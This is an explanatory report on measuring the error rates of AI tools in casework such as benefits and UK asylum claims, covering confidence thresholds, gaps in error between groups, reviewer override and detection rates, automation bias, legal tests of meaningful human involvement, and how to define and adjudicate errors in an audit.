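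Changing the material caused a larger drop in performance. The researchers used six sets of questions that the classifier had not been trained on, and the model answered 65% of them correctly. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, accuracy among the answers released using the best score fell from 95% to 88%, so the error rate more than doubled. Even when the threshold was reset using the new answers, only 20.7% of them could be released at 95% accuracy using the best score, and no more than 0.4% using any other score.

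Alves and Vermeersch work for Egen AI, a consulting company that sells AI services and paid for the study. They have not released their code. Their judge was the same 2-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers, so its 0.5% doesn't show how a large current model would perform as a judge. The grading rule mainly checked whether the answer contained the reference wording, which is much simpler than judging a benefit claim. An office therefore shouldn't use these percentages to forecast its automation rate. The finding that well-calibrated scores can be useless for routing is safer to generalise because it follows from the definitions.

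### When a higher rate does mean a better system

Within each accuracy column of that table, a higher rate does indicate a better system, because every score had to meet the same accuracy target on the same kind of questions. At the 95% target, 62 of every 100 answers would need no human involvement with the internal-state classifier, compared with 23 with the text-only classifier.

An insurer can compare two products the same way. Suppose it tests both on the same recent claims, experts judge the results, and each product has a released-error rate of 2%. If one releases 70% of claims and the other 50%, the first is better, at least for that insurer's mix of claims. The second vendor could lower its threshold to reach 70% too, but that would only move its product along the existing curve, and the error rate would probably rise. If the product itself improved, it could release more claims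 with the error rate still at 2%.

The model's accuracy also limits the rate, however good the score is. If a model gets 81% of answers right, a perfect score would rank all of those first, and the office could add wrong answers until they made up 5% of the total. It could then release 81/0.95, or about 85%, of all answers, compared with 62% using the best score tested. On the unfamiliar questions, where the model gets 65% right, the limit is 65/0.95, or 68%. A low rate at a fixed accuracy can therefore come from a model that makes too many mistakes or from a score that doesn't separate them from the right answers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) separates these and other causes of the shortfall, which helps a developer decide what to fix.

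### Error gaps between groups

A system can meet an accuracy target for all released cases while doing poorly on some of them. Suppose 9,000 claimants belong to a majority group and 1,000 to a minority. The system releases 7,400 majority claims with 74 errors and 600 minority claims with 48. The released-error rate is 122 out of 8,000, or about 1.5%, but it is 1% for the majority and 8% for the minority. The automation rate is also higher for the majority, at 82% compared with 60% for the minority.

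*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known early evidence that selective release can widen such gaps. The study tested image and text models on five datasets and measured accuracy by group as the models answered fewer cases. In one task, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another. When they went from answering every case to answering half, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. In a task on hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell, because the model was often most confident about that group when it was wrong.

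Jones and colleagues chose datasets on which models were known to rely on misleading shortcuts. In chest X-rays, for example, a model can learn to detect fluid around the lungs by looking for the tube that doctors use to drain it. It then fails on patients without a tube, who may still be waiting for treatment. The results show that selective release can widen gaps between groups, but not how often it does so in ordinary casework. When they trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any selection, having the models answer fewer cases improved accuracy for each group. This training requires group labels, which an office may not have.

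*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) tested models that predict people's income and withhold their least certain predictions. The false-negative rate, the share of actual positives that a model misses, still differed between demographic groups by as much as 40 percentage points, the gap between white men and black women. A method that also withheld predictions at high risk of being unfair cut the widest gap between groups to 20 points.

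An office can also set a separate threshold for each group, but this usually means releasing fewer cases. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tests this on multiple-choice questions grouped by subject and difficulty. When the mix of groups shifted moderately, individual groups exceeded the permitted error rate under a single threshold in up to 47% of trials. Thresholds for nested groups eliminated the observed violations for two of the three models on one benchmark, but reduced the share of questions answered by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, some models answered no questions.

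Choosing a different confidence score can also make results fairer across groups, but no score is fairest everywhere. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, compared two ways of computing confidence in image models, with thresholds set to release about 80% of cases. They defined groups by image background, not by people's characteristics. On bird photographs, switching scores reduced the coverage shortfall for the least-answered group from 13–22 points to 4–6, while overall error rose by about 2 points. On another dataset, the same switch raised the error rate in the worst-served group by 5 to 7 points. For one model, switching did no better than adding random noise to the original score, which evens out coverage by making the score less informative.

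Escalating a case can disadvantage the person it concerns. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) analyses UK law on systems that withhold uncertain predictions from the person making the decision. Loan applicants from groups with little credit history are more likely to get an uncertain prediction, and so to wait longer and depend on an individual loan officer's judgement. The researchers argue that this could amount to unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, even though the threshold is the same for everyone. They favour showing the officer every prediction and flagging the uncertain ones, though they say it is unclear whether this leads to better decisions. Their credit and reoffending cases are hypothetical, but an office that holds data on claimants' characteristics can combine it with its routing log to see how often it escalates each group.

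## Checking what the human reviewers contribute

Escalating a case reduces errors only if the reviewer handles it better than the software would have. The easiest relevant figure to find is the override rate, the share of reviewed AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. It comes from the same log as the automation rate and is just as hard to interpret by itself.

### What 20 overrides can mean

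In this invented example, reviewers see 1,000 AI outputs and override 20 of them. Each column fits that record.

| | All errors caught | Most errors missed | Some overrides mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs shown to reviewers | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Correct outputs changed to wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 5 |
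| Errors left after review | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Reviewer detection rate | 100% | 40% | 50% |

The override rate is 2% in every column, including the second, where the software is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers approve three out of every five errors. A manager therefore can't conclude from the override rate alone that the software is nearly always right.

The reviewer detection rate, the share of wrong outputs shown to a reviewer that the reviewer catches, is what separates the columns. Let x be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. Then

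override rate = x·d + (1 − x)·f

and, if reviewers properly fix every error they catch, the error rate after review is

h = x·(1 − d) + (1 − x)·f

The log supplies only the left-hand side of the first equation, which has three unknowns on the right.

Changes in the override rate are also hard to interpret. If the rate falls from 4% to 2% over a year, the software may be making half as many errors, or the reviewers may be catching half as many. A high override rate can mean that the software is poor or that reviewers distrust good software.

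Screen design can also affect the override rate. In August 2025 the campaign group Privacy International complained to the ICO about two Home Office tools that make recommendations in immigration enforcement, such as whether someone should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. According to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*, the group alleges that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept the recommendations with little scrutiny. If that is right, a low override rate for those tools would partly reflect how much easier it is to agree than to override.

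### Planting known errors

An office can measure reviewers' detection rate by planting known errors in their normal queue. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, their detection rate is about 40%. If they also catch 20 genuine errors over the same period, those should be about 40% of the genuine errors they saw, which means they saw about 50 (20/0.4) and missed about 30. Someone has to confirm that the reviewers were right to override those 20 outputs, because mistaken overrides would inflate the estimate.

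The number of planted errors matters. With 40 caught out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 31% to 50%, which puts the total number of genuine errors between 40 and 65. With 4 caught out of 10, the interval runs from 17% to 69%, and the total could be anything from about 30 to 120. (Chance variation in the 20 genuine catches widens both ranges.)

The calculation also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If reviewers catch 40% of the planted errors but only 20% of the real ones, the 20 real errors they caught came from a total of 100, and 80 got through. Planted errors are more likely to be easier to spot than harder. Someone inventing an error tends to change a digit or a date, which a reviewer can see on the page, while a language model may leave out a fact that the reviewer would notice only by reading the source.

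The test is more realistic if it reuses errors that the software made and someone later found, though these may be easier to catch than average, since someone did find them. It helps to plant several types of error and calculate a detection rate for each, because a reviewer who catches nearly every wrong amount may still miss most omissions.

The software must stop a planted error from taking effect even if the reviewer approves it. The office also has to leave planted cases out of its ordinary figures. Otherwise, the reviewers' 60 overrides in 1,100 outputs in this example would make the override rate appear to rise from 2% to 5.5%.

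Airports have used this method for years under the name "threat image projection". Software adds a picture of a weapon or a bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and the screener has to respond as if it were real. The software then tells the screener the item was artificial and records whether they caught it. Real bombs are so rare that an airport could not calculate a detection rate from them. The method has the weakness described above, because screeners who learn to recognise the library's pictures will score better on them than on a real weapon.

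Planted errors can also help show whether the one-click approvals in an insurer's log involve real review. If reviewers approve planted errors about as often as they approve correct outputs, their approvals do nothing to catch errors.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that imitated baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did. People who find nothing in image after image give up each search sooner.

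Reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of errors as the software improves. Taking those miss rates as a rough guide, software that is wrong in 10% of cases would leave errors in 1.6% of cases after review, and software that is wrong in 1% would leave errors in 0.3%. The better software still leaves far fewer errors, but its advantage shrinks from a factor of 10 before review to a factor of about five afterward. Reading a benefit claim is a different task from searching a picture, so an office would have to measure its own miss rates.

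Planting errors may also make reviewers more alert than usual, because it raises the share of outputs that are wrong. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, or 5%. Adding 100 planted errors raises the share to 150 of 1,100, or nearly 14%. If the office then stops planting errors, the detection rate it measured may overstate how many errors reviewers catch in normal work. If it continues, the extra alertness is a benefit, which is one reason for airports to keep projecting images.

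### Automation bias

Automation bias is a reviewer's tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when the evidence contradicts it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected cancer. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but 12 of these ratings were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

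The researchers had in effect planted errors, and even the best readers failed to correct more than half of them. But testing whether a wrong suggestion leaves reviewers worse off than no suggestion requires a comparison group that works unaided.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) included such a group. In this Google DeepMind study, the task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models was accurate. Experienced raters had already supplied the reference answers. The AI rater searched the web, selected evidence and produced a verdict 50 times for each sentence. Its final verdict was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with that verdict.

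In the baseline, 475 people recruited online rated the same sentences without help. They were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote, compared with 87.7% for the AI. The researchers then kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority for the other 280 sentences. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, more often than either the AI or the human majority alone.

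The gain came entirely from those 280 sentences, on which the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. In the terms used for the benefits office, the automation rate was about 85%, the released-error rate about 7.6% and the human-stream error rate 28.7%. People had the harder sentences, and the AI would have got nearly 40% of them wrong, so human review prevented about 30 errors overall.

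There are two reasons to expect less in an ordinary office. The researchers did not test their threshold on new sentences. They also collected an average of five to six ratings per sentence, while most caseworkers review a case alone.

The study's second part tested what help to give the reviewers. New groups, averaging 72 people, rated low-confidence sentences while seeing different parts of the AI's work. Unaided individuals were right 69.3% of the time on the 280 sentences. Seeing the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, raised this to 73.3%. No other form of help produced a statistically significant improvement.

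The averages combine a gain when the AI's verdict was right with a loss when it was wrong. When the verdict was right, unaided raters agreed with the reference answer 71.3% of the time, and raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts did so 84–86% of the time. When the verdict was wrong, raters who saw all of this did significantly worse than unaided raters. Showing the verdict with a confidence level also misled raters, even without the reasoning. The instructions had warned them that the AI could be mistaken.

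Showing raters only the evidence avoided this trade-off. Raters who saw just the search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the AI was right and 64.0% of the time when it was wrong. Unaided raters were right 61.5% of the time on the sentences the AI got wrong, so the evidence did no detectable harm on those. Showing raters two opposing AI arguments also avoided over-reliance, but it didn't make them more accurate, perhaps because they ignored so much text.

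In a follow-up, routing combined with evidence-only help reached 91.3% accuracy, but earlier participants could take part again, so practice may explain some of the improvement. By the third round, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and seeing evidence no longer helped raters. Seeing the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence now made them less accurate than raters working alone.

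An office can apply this fairly directly by showing reviewers the documents behind a recommendation before the recommendation itself. It also has reason to repeat its planted-error test as staff gain experience and after any change to what reviewers see on the screen.

### The Home Office's asylum tools

When the automation rate is zero, the overall error rate equals the human-stream error rate, h, but AI can still affect h. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses two language-model tools in asylum claims, where a wrong refusal can send someone back to danger. One summarises the transcript of the claimant's interview, and the other searches and summarises official information about conditions in the claimant's country. A caseworker makes the decision.

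The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots held between May and December 2024. In the summarisation pilot, caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Caseworkers who had summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing each transcript, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49. A search tool, also piloted, saved an average of 37 minutes per case. Caseworkers reported their own times, and the Home Office picked the participating units because they were available.

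Technical specialists checked every summary before any caseworker saw it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without the tool. This was a sensible way to protect claimants, but it meant that the pilot could not test whether caseworkers would have noticed the bad summaries themselves.

The same removal affects the finding on decision quality. The Home Office reviewed a sample of decisions and found that a similar proportion met its standard with and without the tool, although it published neither the proportions nor the sample size. Because the review compared decisions made with pre-checked summaries to decisions made without summaries, it provides no evidence about decisions made with faulty summaries.

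The quality reviews also have problems. Tuckett (2026), in the independent chief inspector of borders' report *An inspection of asylum casework*, found that only 38% of second-level checks on staff who assess asylum decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025. That was an improvement on the previous year, which overlapped with much of the pilot. Some units were not doing the checks.

The evaluation also reports that 23% of the 26 survey respondents, about six people, were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 42% thought the summaries gave the right amount of information. Some interviewees said they saved little time because the summaries had no references to the transcript. The designers left out references to keep the pilot simple, but this also makes it harder for a caseworker to check a summary.

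The Home Office checked for over-reliance by interviewing caseworkers, none of whom felt that the summary had influenced their decision. This is weak evidence, because people misled by a summary usually don't know it. In Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*, Martha Dark of the campaign group Foxglove described the risk that a person may make the decision but base it on inaccurate information in the summary. If the summary leaves out a threat that the claimant mentioned on page 40, and the caseworker relies on the summary, the tool has affected the decision even though the automation rate is still zero.

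The government says caseworkers don't rely on the tool. When an MP asked for the tools' error rates in April 2026, the minister Alex Norris gave the pilot's figures of 9% and 23%, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). Another MP asked how the department would keep inaccurate summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris answered that the tool cannot decide a claim and that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding one, according to Parallel Parliament. He added that the department regularly checks the quality of interviews and decisions.

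Lawyers have questioned whether this is enough. Cloisters' *Home Office use of AI in asylum decisions may be unlawful* summarises an opinion that three barristers wrote for the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation. Electronic Immigration Network reported that the barristers found no safeguard requiring caseworkers to check the AI's output against the original material. A duty to read all the evidence comes close to such a safeguard, but if caseworkers read the summary first, it may affect how they interpret the transcript. Claimants can't correct a faulty summary because they don't see it.

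Working conditions also affect how well reviewers catch mistakes. Tuckett found that the department had raised its productivity targets in July 2025, and about 84% of caseworkers who answered the inspectors' survey believed that senior managers put quantity before quality. The inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions met the quality standard in the year to October 2025. The Home Office's figure was 62%, and the target was 75%. These figures describe the work of the reviewers whom the department now expects to catch the summarisation tool's mistakes, but they don't measure the tool's effect, because it was not yet in general use. Caseworkers typically left after about 11 months, which gives them little time to improve with practice as the raters in the DeepMind study did.

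The summarisation tool went live on 27 April 2026. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Home Office experts sampled 203 summaries between April and July, and 45 (22%) failed a first check. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* adds that the experts examined 56 summaries at a second stage and failed 30, or about 15% of the original 203. Both shares are higher than the pilot's 9%, but it is unclear what counted as a failure, so the tool may not have got worse.

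These checks measure how accurate the summaries are, not how well caseworkers catch errors. If 15% of summaries contain a serious error and caseworkers notice 90% of those errors, an uncorrected error remains in 1.5% of cases. If they notice only 40%, one remains in 9% of cases. Both detection rates are invented, because neither the pilot nor the later sampling measured the real one.

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* calls for the department to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. It says the department does not plan such an audit. All asylum caseworkers have been using the search tool since July 2025, and a minister confirmed in August 2026 that testing of it had stopped, according to the Electronic Immigration Network.

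Both tools were still in use as of late October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the borders inspector had asked the Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspection topics. The inspector would not confirm which topics it was considering. The Home Office repeated that trained caseworkers make the decisions and said it had committed to publishing updated evaluations.

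### Legal tests of human involvement

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A decision can therefore count as solely automated even if a person clicked the final button. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* applies this test to recruitment and, like the draft guidance described earlier, requires a person to have real influence over the decision before it takes effect.

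The ICO gives the example of a recruitment tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see every candidate's answers and is trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though the decisions on green candidates may involve real human judgement. An employer therefore has to show meaningful human involvement for each candidate or apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

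An average override rate could hide this pattern, because it may look healthy even if the manager overrides many green recommendations and no red ones. Calculating the rate separately for each color of recommendation would reveal the difference. Planting a few strong candidates among those marked red would show whether anyone reads the answers of candidates in that group.

In the EU, an automated score can count as a decision even if another organisation formally makes the final one. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts, and a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in practice. The ruling came too late to bind UK courts, though they may take it into account. It is also uncertain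 how far the reasoning extends to a tool like the asylum summariser, which gives no score or recommendation.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it, and they must remain aware of automation bias. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, public benefits and asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

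None of these tests sets a minimum detection rate. An office could meet a requirement to make reviewers aware of automation bias by warning them about it. But Jain and colleagues warned their raters, and the AI's wrong verdicts still misled them.

### Whether required oversight gives false reassurance

Ben Green, a US scholar of public policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that these policies can do harm. He examined 41 of them and found that they generally depend on people recognising when an algorithm is wrong, which research suggests people do badly. The policies then make governments more comfortable using flawed tools, because a person is supposedly there to catch the errors. When something goes wrong, that person can take the blame instead of those who chose the tool.

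The asylum case fits this argument quite well. When MPs asked about faulty summaries, the minister's answer relied on caseworkers reading everything, but the pilot had never shown those caseworkers the summaries that specialists judged faulty. The mammography results also support Green, since experience reduced the radiologists' errors but did not come close to eliminating them.

Other evidence shows that review can work. In the DeepMind study, people improved on the AI's verdicts on sentences where its confidence was low. In the invoice system described earlier, human correction removed most of the remaining errors. The Home Office's specialists found enough faults to remove 9% of the summaries, though nobody knows how many faults they missed.

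The successful reviewers had advantages that many caseworkers lack. The DeepMind raters received cases in which errors were common, and the unaided ones formed a view without seeing the AI's. The invoice reviewers could compare a number on the screen with a number on the page. The asylum specialists' job was to check summaries, whereas a caseworker uses a summary to get through a long file more quickly. Review is least promising when errors are rare, reviewers see the AI's conclusion before forming their own, and checking it takes almost as long as doing the work from scratch.

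Green's proposal is compatible with this evidence. He would let an agency rely on a particular form of human review only after showing that it works. The Home Office already has much of the material to test this for the asylum summaries. Its specialists have identified summaries with real errors, so it doesn't need to invent realistic ones. The department could give these to caseworkers alongside sound summaries, using closed cases so that no claimant is at risk, and count how many errors the caseworkers notice and how many change the decision. A second group could decide the same cases from the transcripts alone, to show whether a faulty summary leaves caseworkers worse off than no summary.

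## Deciding what counts as an error and who judges it

The Home Office could run that test only with a settled definition of a faulty summary. A released-error rate, e, also depends on how an error is defined, so two auditors who disagree about the definition can report different rates for the same claims.

### Four kinds of fault

An office should write down its definition of an error before anyone judges a case, because reviewers who have seen the results can change the definition to suit them. The definition has to cover at least four kinds of fault. In this invented audit of 400 released rent claims, each faulty claim has only one.

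| Fault | Example | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outcome | The award is 40 a month too high | 8 |
| Right outcome, wrong reason | The software applied last year's rent limit, but the rent is below both limits | 6 |
| Missing fact | The record omits a lodger who pays too little to change the award | 10 |
| Procedural fault | The letter doesn't explain how to appeal | 12 |

The error rate e is 2% (8 out of 400) if only wrong outcomes count, and 9% (36 out of 400) if any fault counts. Either rule is defensible, but a published rate means little unless the office says which rule it used.

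US disability benefits show why judging quality by outcomes alone can be too narrow. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, report that the Social Security Administration often measured quality by whether the final result was acceptable. Its Appeals Council, which reviews the decisions of the agency's judges, adopted a stricter definition that required a good decision to be factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and compliant with policy. The Council's staff found that nearly all errors were inadvertent and probably came from adjudicators skipping steps, which usually still led to an acceptable result but occasionally didn't. The six claims in the second row show a similar risk, because software that applies last year's limit will get the award wrong as soon as someone with a higher rent applies.

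### Grading severity

A drug safety report describes a patient who became ill after taking a medicine. Suppose a company receives 1,000 of these reports, 50 of them about serious harm, and uses software to decide which ones staff read first. One product might mark 20 mild reports as serious, so staff read about some rashes sooner than they need to. Another might mark 20 serious reports as mild, so staff may read about rashes before a fatal liver failure. Both products are 98% accurate, but the second misses 40% of the serious reports. The company needs a separate, much lower error tolerance for serious reports.

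Severity also depends on the task. Safety reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, welcomed software that finds duplicate reports but not software that judges whether a drug caused the illness, according to Ball, Talal and colleagues (2024), in *Trust but Verify*. A wrong duplicate match usually does less harm than a wrong judgement about cause, and a reviewer can check it more easily. (Even so, wrongly merging reports of two deaths would remove one from the count.)

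*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical proposal, grades each type of field by what the office does with it, from C0 (cosmetic) to C4 (critical for safety, compliance or the law). A date might be C2 in a search index and C4 if it determines a filing deadline.

The proposal also warns against approving a system on its average score. If software reads 19 of 20 fields perfectly but always gets the bank account number wrong, its average accuracy is 95%, but no payment reaches the right account. An office can avoid this by setting a limit for each critical kind of error.

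### Accuracy per field and per case

Suppose a vendor says that its software reads each field correctly 99% of the time, and a case has 20 fields. If errors in different fields are independent, the share of cases with every field right is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

so about 18% of cases contain at least one error. For 99% of cases to be fully right, each field would have to be right about 99.95% of the time. As with the steps of a claim, errors tend to cluster in the same cases, and the true share could be anywhere from 80% to 99%.

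Some fields matter more than others. If only six of the 20 are critical, about 94% of cases have no critical error, which is a more useful figure for deciding what to release. The financial-document proposal scores the critical facts as a complete set. It applies the same rule to confidence scores, so a case with 20 fields at 0.99 confidence each does not have an overall confidence of 0.99.

A fact is correct only if its value, unit, period, sign, and the person or company it belongs to are all correct. In the proposal's made-up example, a bank statement shows 480,000 leaving an account for payroll, and a model reads it as money coming in. The fact is wrong because the sign is wrong, even though nearly every character is correct. The proposal contains no data, so it is unclear how often this happens.

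How errors are scored matters even when the task is to extract a short list of facts. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?*, tested two models on extracting safety information from FDA reports. A small specialised model had an F1 score of 0.54, and a general one not trained for the task had 0.42. F1 combines the share of the relevant information a model found with the share of its findings that were correct. The scoring depended on where each phrase began and ended, and some of the general model's errors were misplaced boundaries. A regulator who has to trace each fact back to the text might count those as errors even if someone who only wanted to know which drug a report named might not.

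The rule also has to fit the task. In *The Checking Problem*'s reconciliation test, models had to say whether a closing balance matched a list of transactions and, if not, by how much it was off. One model scored 32% overall. It did about as well as guessing on the yes-or-no part and far worse on the amount, so marking only the first part would have overstated its performance. *The Checking Problem* also scored summaries of real fund documents by whether the quoted passages appeared in the source. This check takes no judgement, but it can't detect a fact that the summary left out.

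### Reaching an expert verdict

For tasks that do take judgement, an office can reach an expert verdict on each case in an audit sample as follows. (How many cases it needs is a separate calculation.)

1. Write the error definition and the severity grades, with examples of borderline cases.
2. Give the first reviewer the original evidence without the AI output, and have them decide the case from scratch.
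3. Have a second reviewer decide the same case without seeing the first reviewer's answer.
4. Compare both answers with the AI output, and record each fault by kind and severity.
5. Send any disagreement to a third reviewer, who sees both answers and the reasons for them but not who gave them.
6. If the evidence doesn't settle the case, record it as unresolved. Keep all the original answers.

The first reviewer works without the AI output because people who see a wrong verdict tend to accept it, as the raters in the DeepMind study did. An auditor who made the same mistake would underestimate e. A blind review takes as long as doing the case by hand. If the office doesn't have time for two blind reviews, the second reviewer can see the AI output, which may also point to a fact that the first one overlooked.

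The second reviewer is there because experts make mistakes too. The answer key in *The Checking Problem* had one wrong entry, which listed a client as meeting certain size thresholds when its figures fell below all of them. Two models lost marks for giving the correct answer, and a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. None of the study's automated checks caught the error. The author, who worked alone, noticed it only because the result looked implausible.

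Even careful experts disagree on some questions. In an FDA study that Ball and colleagues describe, three experts judged how likely a drug was to have caused the reported illness. When their answers were sorted into two categories, all three agreed on 61% of reports. In the other 39%, one of the three possible pairs agreed, so two of the three experts picked at random would have agreed about 74% of the time (61% + 39%/3). An office that audits such judgements with two reviewers, and uses a third to settle disagreements, should expect to send about a quarter of its cases to the third.

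On a yes-or-no question, at least two of three reviewers always agree, so a majority doesn't prove that the evidence supports an answer. One of the two groups in the FDA study combined "unlikely" with "unassessable", so a report that nobody could judge counted the same as one where the drug probably wasn't the cause. The third reviewer therefore needs the option of leaving a case unresolved.

Suppose reviewers find 12 of 400 claims wrong and can't resolve another 8. The error rate is then between 3% if all 8 were right and 5% if all 8 were wrong. Dropping the unresolved claims would give 12 out of 392, or 3.1%, which looks more certain than it is and lies near the bottom of the range.

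It also helps to record why reviewers disagreed. One of them may have made a mistake, the evidence may be ambiguous, the documents may contradict each other, or the definition of an error may be too vague. If the definition is too vague, the office should fix it and judge the affected cases again. Two reviewers who learned the same wrong rule will agree, so a low disagreement rate doesn't prove that the verdicts are right.

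### Why kappa drops when errors are rare

Researchers often summarise agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often reviewers would agree if each marked as many cases wrong as they actually did but picked them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

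In this example, two reviewers each catch 90% of real errors and mark 1% of correct cases as wrong, and their mistakes are independent. They judge 1,000 cases from a poor system and 1,000 from a good one.

| | Half of cases wrong | 2% of cases wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers mark it wrong | 405 | 16 |
| Only one marks it wrong | 100 | 23 |
| Neither marks it wrong | 495 | 961 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 98% |
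| Chance agreement | 50% | 95% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The reviewers are equally skilled in both columns and agree more often in the second, yet kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.57. When nearly every case is correct, random marking would produce 95% agreement. Kappa is calculated on the remaining 5%, so a few disagreements lower it sharply. An office that required a kappa of 0.7 would therefore reject these reviewers for the good system, even though it would accept them for the poor one.

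Raw agreement can mislead in the other direction. If each reviewer marks 10 of 1,000 cases wrong and no case is on both lists, they agree on 98% of cases but on no errors. Kappa is then about −0.01, which describes their agreement better. It is safest to publish the counts in the first three rows. Those in the second column show that 39 cases were marked wrong by at least one reviewer and only 16 by both.

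### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Running the full procedure on every sampled case is expensive, so an office can have single reviewers judge most of the sample and then correct for their mistakes. To make the correction, it needs the reviewers' detection rate and their false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct cases they mark as wrong. It can measure both by giving the same reviewers some cases that already have expert verdicts.

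If t is the true error rate, the share of cases that reviewers mark follows the same equation as the override rate:

observed rate = detection rate × t + false-alarm rate × (1 − t)

and solving for t gives

t = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation and credits the method to Rogan and Gladen (1978). If reviewers mark 3% of cases as wrong, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the true error rate is (3 − 1)/(80 − 1), or about 2.5%. In 10,000 cases, there would be about 253 real errors. Reviewers would catch about 202 of them and wrongly mark 97 correct cases, so nearly a third of the 300 cases they mark would be correct.

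When errors are rare, the corrected error rate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. The same 3% observed rate would give a corrected rate of 3.1% if the false-alarm rate were 0.5%, and 1.3% if it were 2%. Measuring a false-alarm rate that small takes many correct cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a language model that judged whether pairs of peer-review items were similar. The model gave 3 false alarms on 94 dissimilar pairs, a rate of 3.2% with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 9%.

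If the observed rate is below the false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number, which that study replaced with zero. For an office, such a zero would mean only that false alarms could explain everything the reviewers marked.

The correction also becomes unstable when the detection and false-alarm rates are close, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. With a detection rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 15%, a one-point change in the observed error rate moves the corrected rate by 20 points. The detection and false-alarm rates must also hold for the cases being audited, but reviewers who did well on simple claims may catch far fewer errors in complicated ones.

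### What AI graders save

An AI grader is a language model that marks another system's output. If two people each spend 20 minutes on a case, judging 1,000 cases takes 667 hours of work. If an AI grader marks all 1,000 and the two people judge only 200 of them, the human work falls to 133 hours. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of combination, using the human verdicts to estimate the grader's two rates for the correction above.

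The saving is smaller when errors are rare. At an error rate of 2%, those 200 cases would contain about four errors, far too few to measure a detection rate. The office would have to judge more cases or add some with known errors.

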